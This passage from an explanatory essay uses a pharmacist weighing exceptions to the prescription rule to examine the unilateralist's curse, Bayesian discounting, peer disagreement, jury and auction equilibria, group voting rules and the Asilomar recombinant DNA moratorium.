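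An allowance for selection may be needed again in two cases. The first is when the person picked among measurements of the same thing. Senn says a Bayesian must take account of the selection if a scientist splits 200 measurements of one drug into ten batches and reports the best batch. Mudd and colleagues make the same distinction: the prior is enough when someone launches the best of many different changes, but not when they test one change repeatedly and keep only the favorable tests.

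When someone picks the most favorable of several arguments for a single exception, discounting it as if it were the only argument is not enough. Suppose the pharmacist considers ten independent arguments about one patient, each with a typical error of 1, and remembers only the most favorable, which puts the request at +1.5. If she discounts it as a single argument, she gets +0.25 and dispenses, but if she accounts for its being the best of ten, she gets about −0.27 and refuses.

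The other problem is that her prior may be wrong. Dawid himself, in a comment on Senn's 2013 article, said that selecting after seeing the data can make the conclusion depend much more on the prior, especially when the person is looking for the best option. He thought that a prior chosen uncritically might lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe". Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) give the same warning in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a short early version of the Meta paper. In the next table, the true prior always has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pharmacist applies the formula correctly using the prior she believes.

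| What she believes | Estimate she requires | Benefit she expects per exception | Benefit she gets | Total per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true prior | 1 | +0.32 | +0.32 | +2.5 |
| Typical request is worth 0 | 0 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −2.0 |
| Typical request is worth −2 | 2 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +1.3 |
| Requests vary twice as much | 0.25 | +0.62 | +0.01 | +0.2 |

If she overestimates the benefit of granting the typical request, she halves all her estimates but still makes exactly the exceptions she would have made without the correction. If she underestimates it, she loses about half of the possible gain, but the exceptions she makes turn out better than she expected. When the rule is good, too much skepticism therefore does less harm than too little in this example, though this would not hold if the stakes were much higher in the rare cases where an exception is justified.

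The last row describes what is probably the most common error. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people who know little about a kind of case tend to use a prior that is too wide, which leaves some of the curse uncorrected. An infinitely wide prior makes $k$ equal to one, which means taking every estimate at face value. Someone who declines to use a prior is in effect using that one, and treating an exception worth +1,000 as no less plausible than one worth +1.

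Senn's 2008 article also shows that the estimate can depend heavily on a part of the prior that few people would think to specify, which is how similar drugs in the same class are. Suppose a drug in a chemical class of 100 has a measured effect of 3, the others in the class average 1, and the prior mean is zero. If the prior treats all drugs as unrelated, the best estimate of the drug's true effect is 2, whatever the results for the others. If the prior treats all drugs in a class as equally good, the estimate is about 1. If a quarter of the real variation is between classes and the rest is within them, the estimate is about 2.2. A single measurement cannot show which of these priors is right.

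### Choosing the comparison class

Someone who wants an exception may object that the prior decides the matter before anyone has looked at the case. For example, the pharmacist might put the request from the man with the photograph of his father's prescription at +1.5. He is asking for a drug without a prescription, and such requests may be worth −1 on average. He is also asking for opioids just before closing time, and those requests might average −2. If he is a regular customer with a sick relative as well, requests from that group might average 0. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$ in each group, the corrected estimates are +0.25, −0.25 and +0.75. The first and third estimates favor dispensing and the second doesn't, although her judgment of the man is the same in all three.

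The complaint is fair when the evidence about the case is weak. Changing the prior mean by one unit changes the corrected estimate by $1 - k$, which is half a unit here. If she could reach the hospital and reduce her typical error to 0.5, the estimate would change by only a fifth of a unit. The three classes would then give estimates of +1.0, +0.8 and +1.2, so she could dispense without settling which class was right. A person who thinks a comparison is unfair to him can therefore respond by supplying evidence that someone can check.

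Choosing the class can also introduce the selection effect that the discount is meant to correct. Someone who tries several classes and keeps the one most favorable to departing from the rule is choosing the highest of several estimates. She would do better to fix the class before she estimates the benefit, based on facts that she won't use again in the estimate. If she raises her estimate because the man is a regular customer, and also compares him only with regular customers, she has counted that fact twice.

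Priors can also be tested against a run of cases. A prior mean of −1 implies that about 24% of her estimates will be above zero, while a prior mean of 0 implies 50%, and 100 requests are enough to tell these apart. Mudd and colleagues recommend a more general form of this check, in which the analyst simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. Narrow classes have few cases to test. Few pharmacists, for example, have seen more than a handful of sons with photographs of oxycodone prescriptions. A hierarchical model can then shrink the average for the narrow class toward the average for the broader one, with more shrinkage when the narrow class has fewer cases.

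She often doesn't need to know the prior mean exactly. If her estimate is +1.5, and the true values of requests vary as much as her estimates err, discounting changes her decision only when the average request is worth less than −1.5. If she and a colleague have the same estimate for this man but disagree about whether to dispense, they probably disagree about that average. The pharmacy's records of similar requests might settle the disagreement, but further discussion of how honest he seemed won't.

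## What should an agent conclude from being the only one who would act?

Discounting an estimate for the prior accounts for what such requests are usually worth, but not for what other people think about this one. If other competent pharmacists have judged the same request, their judgments are evidence too. A pharmacist sometimes knows what they concluded, but often she has to consider what it would mean if nobody else were willing to dispense.

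### When a colleague disagrees

Suppose the usual prior holds ($m = -1$, $\tau = \sigma = 1$) and she puts a request at +2. Her corrected estimate is +0.5, so she should dispense. Then a colleague tells her that he put the same request at −1. He is as reliable as she is, starts from the same prior and makes his own independent errors. With these figures the prior mean and the two estimates deserve equal weight, so the request is worth, on average,

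$$\frac{-1 + 2 - 1}{3} = 0$$

and dispensing no longer looks any better than refusing.

A colleague's opinion can also help the patient. If both pharmacists estimate a request's value at +0.7, each alone would correct that to −0.15 and refuse, but if they share their estimates, they should value it at about +0.13 and dispense.

She learns less if he tells her only that he refused. If he discounts his own estimates properly, his refusal means that his estimate was below 1. This lowers her corrected estimate from +0.5 to about +0.27, so she should still dispense. If four such colleagues had refused, her corrected estimate would be about −0.09, and she should refuse too.

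Philosophers discuss this problem as peer disagreement. Epistemic peers are people who are equally likely to be right about the question. The equal-weight view is that someone who disagrees with a peer should give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Jonathan Matheson's defense of this view, explains that the view is appealing because an outsider looking at two peers would see no reason to favor either.

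The main rivals are steadfast views, on which a person may sometimes rationally keep her belief although a peer disagrees. On these views, people can trust themselves, and others can't veto a belief just by rejecting it. But Syndicate also describes a drawback. People who stand firm often do so because they think they have private evidence or that the other person is systematically misled, and then they don't really regard that person as a peer. Without such a reason, they risk being dogmatic. The debate is fairly young (in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances and Matheson call the field "a mere infant"), and philosophers haven't settled it.

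Assuming the two pharmacists' errors are equally large, their original estimates should get equal weight, but this doesn't apply to their conclusions. Her conclusion was +0.5 and his was −1, so averaging them would give −0.25 instead of 0. That is too low because each pharmacist had already moved toward the prior mean, so averaging their conclusions counts the prior twice.

The steadfast view is more convincing as a doubt about whether the two pharmacists are peers. If her typical error were 0.5 and his were 1, the same two estimates would leave the request worth +1.0, and she should dispense. But she needs a reason other than his disagreement to think she is more accurate. If both have a typical error of 1, their estimates should differ by 3 or more only about 3% of the time, so before combining them, the pharmacists should check whether one of them has misread the prescription or knows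 something the other doesn't.

### Why people with different priors can go on disagreeing

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people must hold the same conclusion, even if their evidence is different, when they start from the same prior and their rationality and current conclusions are common knowledge. Conclusions are common knowledge when each person knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this would remove the unilateralist's curse, since in a group whose members all make the same estimate, no one is more optimistic than the rest.

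The pharmacists can agree without showing each other their evidence. She says "+0.5" and he says "−1". Each knows the other's prior and typical error, so each can work back to the other's original estimate, and both arrive at 0. They could still both be wrong, since the theorem is only about agreement.

Now suppose that he thinks the typical request is worth −2, while she thinks it is worth −1. After hearing the same two estimates, she values this request at 0 and he values it at −0.33. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and repeating their conclusions to each other won't bring them closer, but more shared evidence would. With ten independent estimates in common, their values would differ by only 0.09.

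Bostrom and colleagues consider the assumption of identical priors problematic, and they add that it can be hard to make everyone's honest conclusions common knowledge. The first problem seems especially serious for claims that a rule should not apply. Someone who wants to set a rule aside often thinks less of it than its defenders do. This is a difference in priors, so Aumann's theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree.

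### Judging the act as if nobody else would do it

A pharmacist who can't ask the others can still allow for what they might think. Her decision changes whether the patient gets the drug only if all the others would refuse, since otherwise he would get it from one of them. She should therefore judge the request assuming that they would all refuse.

This describes a patient going from one pharmacy to the next quite well. He has come to this pharmacist because the ones he asked earlier refused, and her refusal will keep the drug from him only if those he asks later refuse too. She doesn't have to believe that they will. She can ignore the possibility that one of them will say yes, because her decision would then make no difference.

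Bostrom and colleagues take the idea from auctions, where economists call it bid shading. A sensible bidder works out what the prize would be worth if hers turned out to be the highest bid, and bids with that lower value in mind. For $N$ people who would each act if their estimate were above a threshold $T$, the corresponding calculation is

$$p(\mu \mid V, \text{decisive}) \;\propto\; p(\mu)\, f(V-\mu)\, F(T-\mu)^{N-1}$$

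Here $p(\mu)$ is the prior, $f(V-\mu)$ is how likely an error of size $V-\mu$ is, and $F(T-\mu)^{N-1}$ is the chance that everyone else's estimate falls below the threshold. This chance is small when the act is very good, because someone else would probably have noticed. So supposing that nobody else would act makes high values of $\mu$ less likely.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for acting when the prior mean is 0 and the true values and the errors each have a variance of 1. One person alone should act on any estimate above 0. With two people, each should require 0.54, and with four, each should require 1. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone knows these distributions and uses the same threshold.

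Under the better rule, with its prior mean of −1, even a lone pharmacist needs an estimate of 1 because of the discount. By the same calculation, the required estimate is 1.26 with two pharmacists and about 1.62 with five. The next table returns to the year in which 1,000 patients could each ask up to five pharmacists.

| How each of the five decides | Estimate required | Patients supplied | Total effect |
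|---|---|---|---|
| Takes her estimate at face value | 0 | 551 | −220 |
| Discounts it as if she were the only pharmacist | 1 | 242 | +15 |
| Also allows for being decisive | 1.62 | 113 | +43 |

The discount prevents most of the harm, but five pharmacists who discount as if they were alone still do less good than the 25 units one such pharmacist would achieve by herself. If each also allows for the fact that her decision matters only when the other four refuse, together they do more good than the lone pharmacist, because when one of them underrates a patient's strong case, another may still act on it.

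The right threshold depends on how the others make their decisions. If the other four took their estimates at face value, they would be quick to dispense, and their refusals would be strong evidence against the request. She would then need an estimate of about 4.3. But if they refused everyone as a matter of policy, she would learn nothing from their refusals and could go back to requiring 1.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this in practice, because people at best roughly approximate ideal reasoners and the value of an act seldom comes as a single number. A pharmacist would also have to guess how many others the patient might ask. She could still apply the idea roughly by asking what the others would have to have seen to refuse.

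### Why following your own judgment isn't stable, and never acting isn't either

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse in its usual form applies only to people who ignore the possibility of being decisive. Its argument comes from work on juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) consider juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote. A juror's vote then matters only if all the others vote to convict, in which case the defendant is probably guilty. So a juror whose own impression is that the defendant is innocent may have good reason to vote to convict. The paper shows that requiring unanimity can therefore produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

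The LessWrong essay applies this to an example from Bostrom and colleagues, in which scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing might help people build a weapon or defend against one. Any of the scientists can publish, and they all want the best outcome. Suppose that publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, that each scientist's impression has the same chance $p$ of being right, and that the two possible mistakes are equally serious.

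Say there are five scientists who are each right 75% of the time, and each plans to publish if her own impression is favorable. One of them has a favorable impression. Her choice matters only if the other four stay silent, which would mean that all four have unfavorable impressions. Hers cancels one of those, which leaves three against publishing. With $n$ scientists, the probability that publishing is good is then

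$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n-2}} = \frac{1}{1+3^3} \approx 3.6\%$$

So she should stay silent, despite her favorable impression and without any direct knowledge of what the others think. In a group of three or more, then, it is not an equilibrium for everyone to follow her own impression. (In an equilibrium, nobody could improve the outcome by changing only what she does herself.)

If they all stayed silent whatever they thought, the silence of the other four would tell her nothing. She would be left with her own impression, which is 75% likely to be right, so she should publish. But if everyone reasons this way, they are all following their own impressions again, and the argument for staying silent applies again.

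The solution is for each scientist with a favorable impression to publish only some of the time. The others' silence is then weak evidence against publishing, since some of them may be keeping quiet despite a favorable impression. At a certain probability of publishing, their silence exactly offsets her own impression, so she has no reason to prefer either choice. For fifteen scientists who are each right 75% of the time, that probability is about 15%.

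### How much error is left

By the essay's formulas, the fifteen scientists in this equilibrium still publish a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with almost 99% if they had each followed their own impressions. But they now fail to publish a good paper 18% of the time, which would almost never happen if they followed their impressions. Averaged over good and bad papers, the group is wrong about 30% of the time, while one scientist deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time.

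Adding more scientists doesn't remove the error. As the group grows, each one publishes less often, and the two error rates settle at about 42% and 19%. A more cautious group would publish fewer harmful papers but suppress more good ones. If publishing wrongly were so harmful that scientists should be 70% sure before publishing, a very large group would publish a harmful paper only 12% of the time but suppress a good one 69% of the time. The essay concludes that rational unilateralists are "still rather lousy" and would do far better by taking a majority vote.

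So rational people only partly escape the curse. They avoid the near certainty of a bad outcome, but they may still do worse than one of them would alone. The five pharmacists avoided this because their estimates came in degrees, so they could hold back unless an estimate was unusually high. The scientists in the essay have only a favorable or an unfavorable impression, so they can hold back only at random.

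Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that if identical people can't communicate, the best strategy they can all share is an equilibrium. But if that strategy involves acting at random, each person has only a weak reason to follow it. As long as the others kept to the plan, any one scientist could publish more or less often than 15% of the time without changing the expected outcome. Armstrong adds that the group might do better if its members had different roles. In this example, making one scientist responsible for the decision would reduce the error rate from 30% to 25%.

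### Whether people reason this way

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli and colleagues gave groups of three or six people a problem like the one a jury faces, with each person holding some private information. The groups decided by majority or unanimous vote, and some could discuss the question first. Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. This is roughly what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, although their theory explained individual votes better than it explained the groups' decisions.

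*Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) provides a much larger test, using federal auctions of rights to drill for oil off Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1970. The companies had seismic surveys but were not allowed to drill before bidding. Hendricks and colleagues used each tract's production up to 1991 to estimate what it had been worth, then compared the bids with that estimate.

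The average winning bid was \$6.2 million in 1982 dollars, and the average tract was worth \$10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties. The average profit was therefore \$4.3 million, though production figures from the years of high oil prices after 1973 may make the tracts look more valuable than anyone could have expected. The large companies bid less than they should have expected a tract to be worth, and they were more cautious where more companies were likely to compete. Hendricks and colleagues also tested a model in which companies ignore that winning is evidence they overestimated a tract's value, and rejected it based on the data.

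These companies seem largely to have allowed for the winner's curse before the engineers at Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971. But on tracts with six or fewer likely bidders, Hendricks and colleagues found signs that companies overestimated the value and bid too much.

We should not expect the same of pharmacists. The oil companies bid on hundreds of tracts, paid for their own mistakes and found out whether there was oil. They also employed scouts to watch what their rivals were surveying. The business students who overpaid for jars of coins had much less experience. A pharmacist is more like the students than the oil companies if she makes one exception a year, never hears how it turned out and doesn't know who else the patient asked. The jury experiment suggests that ordinary people can take being decisive into account when someone explains the situation to them and the group is small.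 Neither study shows that people notice on their own that they are in such a situation.

### Armstrong's reply

People may not need to notice the unilateralist's curse if they work within institutions that already deal with it, Armstrong argued in his 2016 response to Bostrom and colleagues. He cites an idea associated with the statesman Edmund Burke, that institutions and traditions contain collective wisdom about restraining dangerous tendencies. Even someone who doubts this in general, he says, can see that institutions adapt to past problems and try to prevent them from recurring. For example, countries already negotiate at length over pollution, and any negotiation would make them compare their estimates of costs and benefits.

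Armstrong also argues that some institutions benefit from individual error. Most people think a typical entrepreneur's idea is worthless, and they are usually right. The curse gives the entrepreneur good reason to think she will probably fail, but it doesn't show that she shouldn't try, because a market needs people to test ideas that the majority has dismissed. He thinks courts, politics and academia also make use of their participants' biases.

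An entrepreneur also can't settle the matter alone, because customers and investors can still turn her down, and if they do, most of the loss falls on her and her backers. Similarly, when a pharmacist asks an on-call doctor to approve a request, the doctor can still refuse. She can reasonably pass on a doubtful request that she shouldn't fill on her own authority, provided that the doctor examines it and doesn't take her call as a sign that it is sound.

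Armstrong gives leaded gasoline as a case where there was no such protection. Governments in the 1920s were not equipped to detect and control pollution, so he thinks the product's designer should have taken much more care. He would ask the same of a large technology company that can introduce a popular but harmful product to a great many people at once. A small company has less need to worry, because regulators are more likely to be able to stop its product afterward.

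### When standing alone is weak evidence

The calculations so far assume that the others are as well informed as the person who would act, that their errors are independent, and that they have all considered the case. If any of these assumptions is false, being the only one willing to act is weaker evidence that she is wrong.

She may have better information. Suppose four colleagues each estimate the value of a request at −1, with a typical error of 1, and she estimates it at +2. If her typical error is also 1, the request is worth −0.5 on average and she should refuse. If speaking to the hospital has reduced her error to 0.5, the request is worth +0.33 on average and she can dispense even though all four disagree. Anyone in her position should be able to say what she knows that the others don't. If she can share it with them, she should, since they may change their minds or explain why the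 information doesn't matter. It is also safer to decide whose information is better before finding out who agrees with her, because otherwise she may judge her colleagues' knowledge by their answers.

The others may all have made the same mistake. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2018) notes that people's opinions aren't always independent, which makes it hard to say how much the number of people who agree should count. If all four colleagues relied on the same misleading note in the patient's file, and so made the same error, they count as one colleague. The request is then worth 0 instead of −0.5. If half of the variance in their errors is shared and the rest is independent, it is worth about −0.17. A pharmacist who learns that four others refused should find out, if she can, whether they judged the request separately or three of them followed the first.

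Finally, the others may never have considered the case. When a patient comes to her because every other pharmacy is closed for the New Year's holiday, no other pharmacist has refused the request. In the example of the five scientists, the other four's silence left only a 3.6% chance that publishing was good, assuming that each of them had thought about publishing and would have done it on a favorable impression. If each of them had only a 50% chance of having thought about it, the chance that publishing is good rises to 44%. If each had a 20% chance, it rises to 66%, and the scientist with the favorable impression should publish.

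This last condition is easy to get wrong, because people who don't act seldom give a reason. Others have often considered breaking an old rule, decided against it and said nothing, so the first person to suggest it may wrongly believe that the idea is new. A pharmacist can often call another pharmacy to find out whether anyone there has considered it. If many people could have done the same thing for a long time, and it is easy to think of, she should probably assume that some of them have already considered it and decided not to.

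## Which group decision rules stop bad exceptions and keep good ones?

A pharmacist who learns that four colleagues refused a request may change her mind, or she may stay convinced that the patient should have the drug. Even if she stays convinced, she can leave the decision to a colleague or a vote, and the argument for doing so doesn't depend on her changing her mind.

Bostrom and colleagues' general advice, the principle of conformity, applies when several people want what is best for everyone and any one of them could carry out or block an act alone. Each should act or block less often, by enough that if everyone did the same, the unilateralist's curse would no longer make the group do so too often. People can comply by sharing their information or by lowering their own estimates to allow for the curse. They can also practice what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference ("comply in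 action, defy in thought"), which means following a norm that hands the decision to the group or to one member, even if they disagree with the result.

Sharing information works best where it is possible. In the earlier example of a year with 1,000 requests worth −1 on average, five pharmacists who pooled their estimates of every request and discounted the average properly would do 63 units of good, compared with 25 for one pharmacist who discounts her own estimates and 83 for perfect judges. But sharing takes time, and the people who could act may not know of one another. If the question is whether to reveal a dangerous discovery, consulting others may itself reveal it. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same facts. Moral deference is meant for these situations.

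### Letting one person decide

Bostrom and colleagues first consider a deliberately arbitrary norm: only the tallest person able to act may do so, and she acts if she thinks it would do good. With five pharmacists and a request worth −1, this cuts the chance of a wrongful supply from 58% to 16%. The tallest pharmacist judges no better than the others, but the norm helps because it selects her by height rather than optimism.

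If the tallest pharmacist decides, the pharmacists don't have to discuss the patient, but they must know who else could supply him and who is tallest. This norm gives no protection if the tallest one is careless or biased, and Bostrom and colleagues think it very unlikely that people would accept it. A pharmacy could get the same benefit by naming one experienced pharmacist to handle all such requests. It would have to name her before the staff heard each other's views of the patient, because otherwise they might well choose an optimist.

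### Deferring to laws and customs

A more practical norm is to defer to existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did so. Many laws already give a decision to a particular official or require a democratic vote. Under the prescription rule, for example, the patient has to go to a doctor. Informal agreements with no legal force can work too. After two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice on them.

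This norm needs little communication, since people only have to know the rule, and it may be accepted easily because the rule often has support already. It also gives the pharmacist a reason to follow the prescription rule even if the rule might be wrong about this patient. If all five pharmacists act on their own judgment, patients who should be refused will usually get the drug, whereas if they all send patients to the doctor, only the doctor's errors matter.

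Hurd argued that the danger of mistakenly breaking a rule on some other day has no bearing on today's decision. That argument doesn't work here, because the danger is to the same patient on the same day. The pharmacist could still object that if the other four follow the rule, breaking it exposes the patient to only one pharmacist's errors. That is true, but if all five reason this way, the chance of a wrongful supply is 58% again.

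In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which says that a person should normally accept an authority if she will comply better with the reasons that apply to her by following its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. They add that their norms don't depend on any one moral theory. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, could treat the norms as real moral principles. Others could accept them as practical guides, as Hurd presumably could.

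Deferring to existing rules fails where no common rule exists. Bostrom and colleagues point out that many international questions have no relevant law, and if people defer to national laws instead, the country most optimistic about an action decides whether it happens. The same happens if each pharmacy writes its own policy on exceptions and the patient can go to the most permissive pharmacy. The existing procedure may also be biased.

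A flat ban keeps the group from making too many exceptions, but it also blocks the good ones. Compared with letting any one of the five pharmacists approve a request, a ban is much better when the average request is worth −1 but much worse when the average is zero.

### Holding a vote, or imagining one

Under another norm, people who could each act alone should push for a majority vote among themselves, follow the result and encourage the others to follow it too. With five voters, a majority approves only if the middle estimate is favorable, so one overly optimistic pharmacist can't approve an exception alone. A vote also reduces the effect of biases that the voters don't share.

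Voting needs more communication and coordination than the other norms. The five pharmacists have to find each other, hear about the request and agree to be bound by the result. If they vote four to one against supplying the patient and the dissenter supplies him anyway, the vote has had no effect.

When people can't communicate, each person can imagine a vote and act only if she thinks a majority would approve. Bostrom and colleagues say this would stop the group from acting too often if everyone predicted the others' views accurately. It should still help somewhat if people overestimate how many agree with them, as long as the most optimistic people realize that they are unusually optimistic.

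That condition is hard to meet. A pharmacist who has only her own estimate will expect her colleagues to agree with it, so whenever she favors supplying the patient, she will predict that most of them would too, and the imagined vote will change nothing. If she also knows that the average request is worth −1, she should expect a typical colleague to approve only when her own estimate is above 1. She would then act as if she had discounted her estimate for the prior, which is an improvement but makes no allowance for being the only one willing to act.

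Bostrom and colleagues expect a good norm to combine these norms, depending on which laws exist and how easily people can communicate. They don't claim that any one of them is best everywhere.

### How many approvals to require

A group can set a voting requirement other than a simple majority. The table compares several requirements for five pharmacists whose errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. Each votes yes if her undiscounted estimate is above zero. The last two columns give the total effect over 1,000 requests.

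| Who must approve | Harmful exception made (worth −1) | Good exception made (worth +1) | Total when the average request is worth −1 | Total when it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 99.99% | −220 | +211 |
| Any two | 18% | 99.7% | −14 | +318 |
| Any three (a majority) | 3.1% | 97% | +49 | +352 |
| Any four | 0.3% | 82% | +53 | +318 |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% | +31 | +211 |
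| One named pharmacist | 16% | 84% | −20 | +282 |

Requiring more approvals stops more exceptions, both bad and good. The first row is Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, and the fifth is their hierarchy. Raising the requirement from one approval to three prevents most of the harmful exceptions and loses only 3% of the good ones. Raising it from three to five loses more than half of the good exceptions and prevents few further mistakes, because few are left.

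The number of approvals a group should require depends on how good the rule is. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a majority is best when people are equally likely to misjudge good and bad projects and projects have zero value on average. If the average is lower, the group should require more approvals. Likewise, in the table, a majority does best under the weaker rule and four approvals do best under the better one.

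The reason is easiest to see if every request is worth either +1 or −1. Each pharmacist approves 84% of the good requests and 16% of the bad ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that the request is good by 5.3, and a refusal divides them by the same number. With $a$ approvals and $r$ refusals,

$$\text{odds after the vote} = \text{odds before} \times 5.3^{\,a-r}$$

Suppose the rule is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, as in the example used earlier to test Moore's argument. Bad requests then outnumber good ones by 19 to 1. If three pharmacists approve and two refuse, the chance that the request is good is about 22%. If four approve and one refuses, the chance is about 89%. So the group should require four approvals.

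In this formula only the margin counts, so a vote of 22 to 19 is as strong evidence as a vote of 4 to 1. That is why Sah and Stiglitz find that, when both kinds of error are equally likely, a group needs only about one extra approval for every two members it adds, and the best requirement gets closer to a simple majority as the group grows. Few people would trust a vote of 22 to 19 that much, and rightly, because the formula assumes that the 41 voters err independently.

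The table also assumes that the pharmacists vote the same way whatever the requirement is. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) study what happens when people adjust their decisions to the rule. In their model of a polyarchy, each of two firms knows that the other has rejected some of the projects it sees, but not which ones. Both firms therefore become stricter than the members of a hierarchy, who know that someone else will check each approval. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a polyarchy may then no longer accept more good projects than a hierarchy.

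In the pharmacists' year, this adjustment shrinks the gap between the two systems from 251 units of good to about 7. If one approval is enough, each pharmacist should require an estimate of 1.62, as calculated earlier, and together they do 43 units of good. If all five must approve, each should approve whenever their estimate is above about −0.7, and together they do about 50. Sah and Stiglitz find that in one special case the polyarchy does better when fewer than half of the projects are good, so which system does better evidently depends on the details. The choice of rule matters most for people who vote on their unadjusted opinions, as most people probably do.

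### When the voters make the same mistake

A vote can't cancel an error that all the voters share. If all five pharmacists make exactly the same error, every rule in the table lets through 16% of the harmful requests and 84% of the good ones.

When the pharmacists share half of the variance in their errors, a majority vote supplies 89% of patients whose requests are worth +1 and 11% of those whose requests are worth −1, compared with 3.1% of the latter when the errors are independent. Unanimity lets through 59% of the good requests and 1.5% of the harmful ones. Bostrom and colleagues cite research showing that some correlation between votes need not make majority voting worse. In this example, though, the shared error removes more than half of a majority's advantage over one pharmacist.

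Adding more pharmacists who see the same photograph and hear the same story therefore helps less than adding someone with different information, such as a nurse at the hospital. It also helps if people write down their votes before they talk, because discussion can spread a mistake as well as correct one, and afterward nobody can tell how many independent opinions the group had.

### Who should have a vote

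Bostrom and colleagues' voting norm gives a vote to everyone able to carry out the act. These people are often easy to identify, but they may be the wrong electorate. Suppose three people could do something that affects millions. Two of them favor it, but almost everyone else affected thinks it harmful. Giving everyone affected a vote may seem morally better.

Counting only the votes of people able to act can also bias the result, since it can leave out those who can't act now because they judged the idea harmful earlier and never prepared. Suppose 20 pharmacists each consider stocking a drug so that they can supply it without a prescription. Supplying it this way would be worth −1, and only those who estimate its value above zero stock the drug. About three will. If only they vote on whether to start supplying it, and they haven't changed their minds, they will vote unanimously in favor,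 although 17 of the 20 judged against the idea. This vote is no safer than letting any one of the 20 decide alone.

Another option is to count the votes of everyone competent to judge. Adding less competent voters can make a small group's decisions worse. If two people with a typical error of 3 join a pharmacist with a typical error of 1 and the majority decides, the group misjudges requests worth −1 or +1 21% of the time, compared with 16% when she decides alone. A large group can make up for its members' poor information, but only if their errors are independent. In that case, 15 people with a typical error of 3 would be wrong about 15% of the time by majority vote.

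Outsiders may also lack information that nobody can safely give them. The scientists in the airborne HIV example can't ask the public whether to publish their method without revealing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the scientists could instead imagine that other people knew the method, and consider whether most of them would vote to release it in the real world, where it is still secret. This avoids the leak, but the scientists are again guessing how others would vote.

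A group may also have reason to exclude some members from a vote. Suppose five countries could each change the world's climate, and four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think it might be unfair to let the fifth country influence the others without giving up anything itself. Excluding it might also encourage countries to accept the result. But exclusion would not stop the fifth country from acting, and the vote would lose one independent opinion.

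Voting can also help a group do harm more effectively. Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses who sincerely believe that their cartel serves the common good. Any of them could destroy it by leaving. If they follow the principle of conformity, they will leave less often, which is bad for everyone outside the cartel. The principle removes one kind of error from a group's decisions, but it doesn't account for the views of people who have no vote.

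### Asilomar

The best-known example of such a procedure concerns recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment until a conference could assess the risks. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type would have given bacteria a resistance their species didn't already have. The other would have joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done pioneering recombinant DNA experiments, also signed the letter.

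Many scientists protested. Yet everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) puts attendance at about 150, mostly American scientists, along with 16 journalists and representatives of companies and government agencies. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

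Any laboratory with the right skills could have broken the moratorium, and some scientists were sure there was no danger. So the agreement very probably stopped people who would otherwise have acted on their own estimates. It worked without a law or a formal vote, and the dissenters complied without changing their minds, as moral deference requires.

But the dissenters seem to have been right. Berg writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that by then, after hundreds of millions of experiments without incident, the overwhelming assessment was that the research posed no risk. The moratorium delayed useful work and, as far as anyone knows, prevented no disaster. This doesn't make it a mistake, because there was little data in 1974. Berg also credits the scientists' openness with winning public trust and helping to avoid restrictive national laws.

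Most of those who decided were scientists with an interest in continuing the research, and critics objected that they were making policy on a matter of public concern. Their interest could have biased them toward going ahead, although some of them had first raised the alarm.

Berg doubts the method would work as well for disputes like the one over embryonic stem cells. At Asilomar the participants disagreed about risks, but they all wanted the research to continue and preferred to write the rules themselves. They also reached a decision before an organized opposition formed. In later disputes, people have had conflicting financial interests or moral and religious views, which Berg thinks may be open to compromise only through politics. A vote can still settle such a dispute, but it doesn't bring the group closer to the right estimate, because the voters aren't all estimating the same thing.

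### What waiting costs

The conference took place seven months after Berg's letter, and the National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, issued the guidelines 17 months after that. The National Library of Medicine says that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly, and that standard rules helped the work move ahead afterward.

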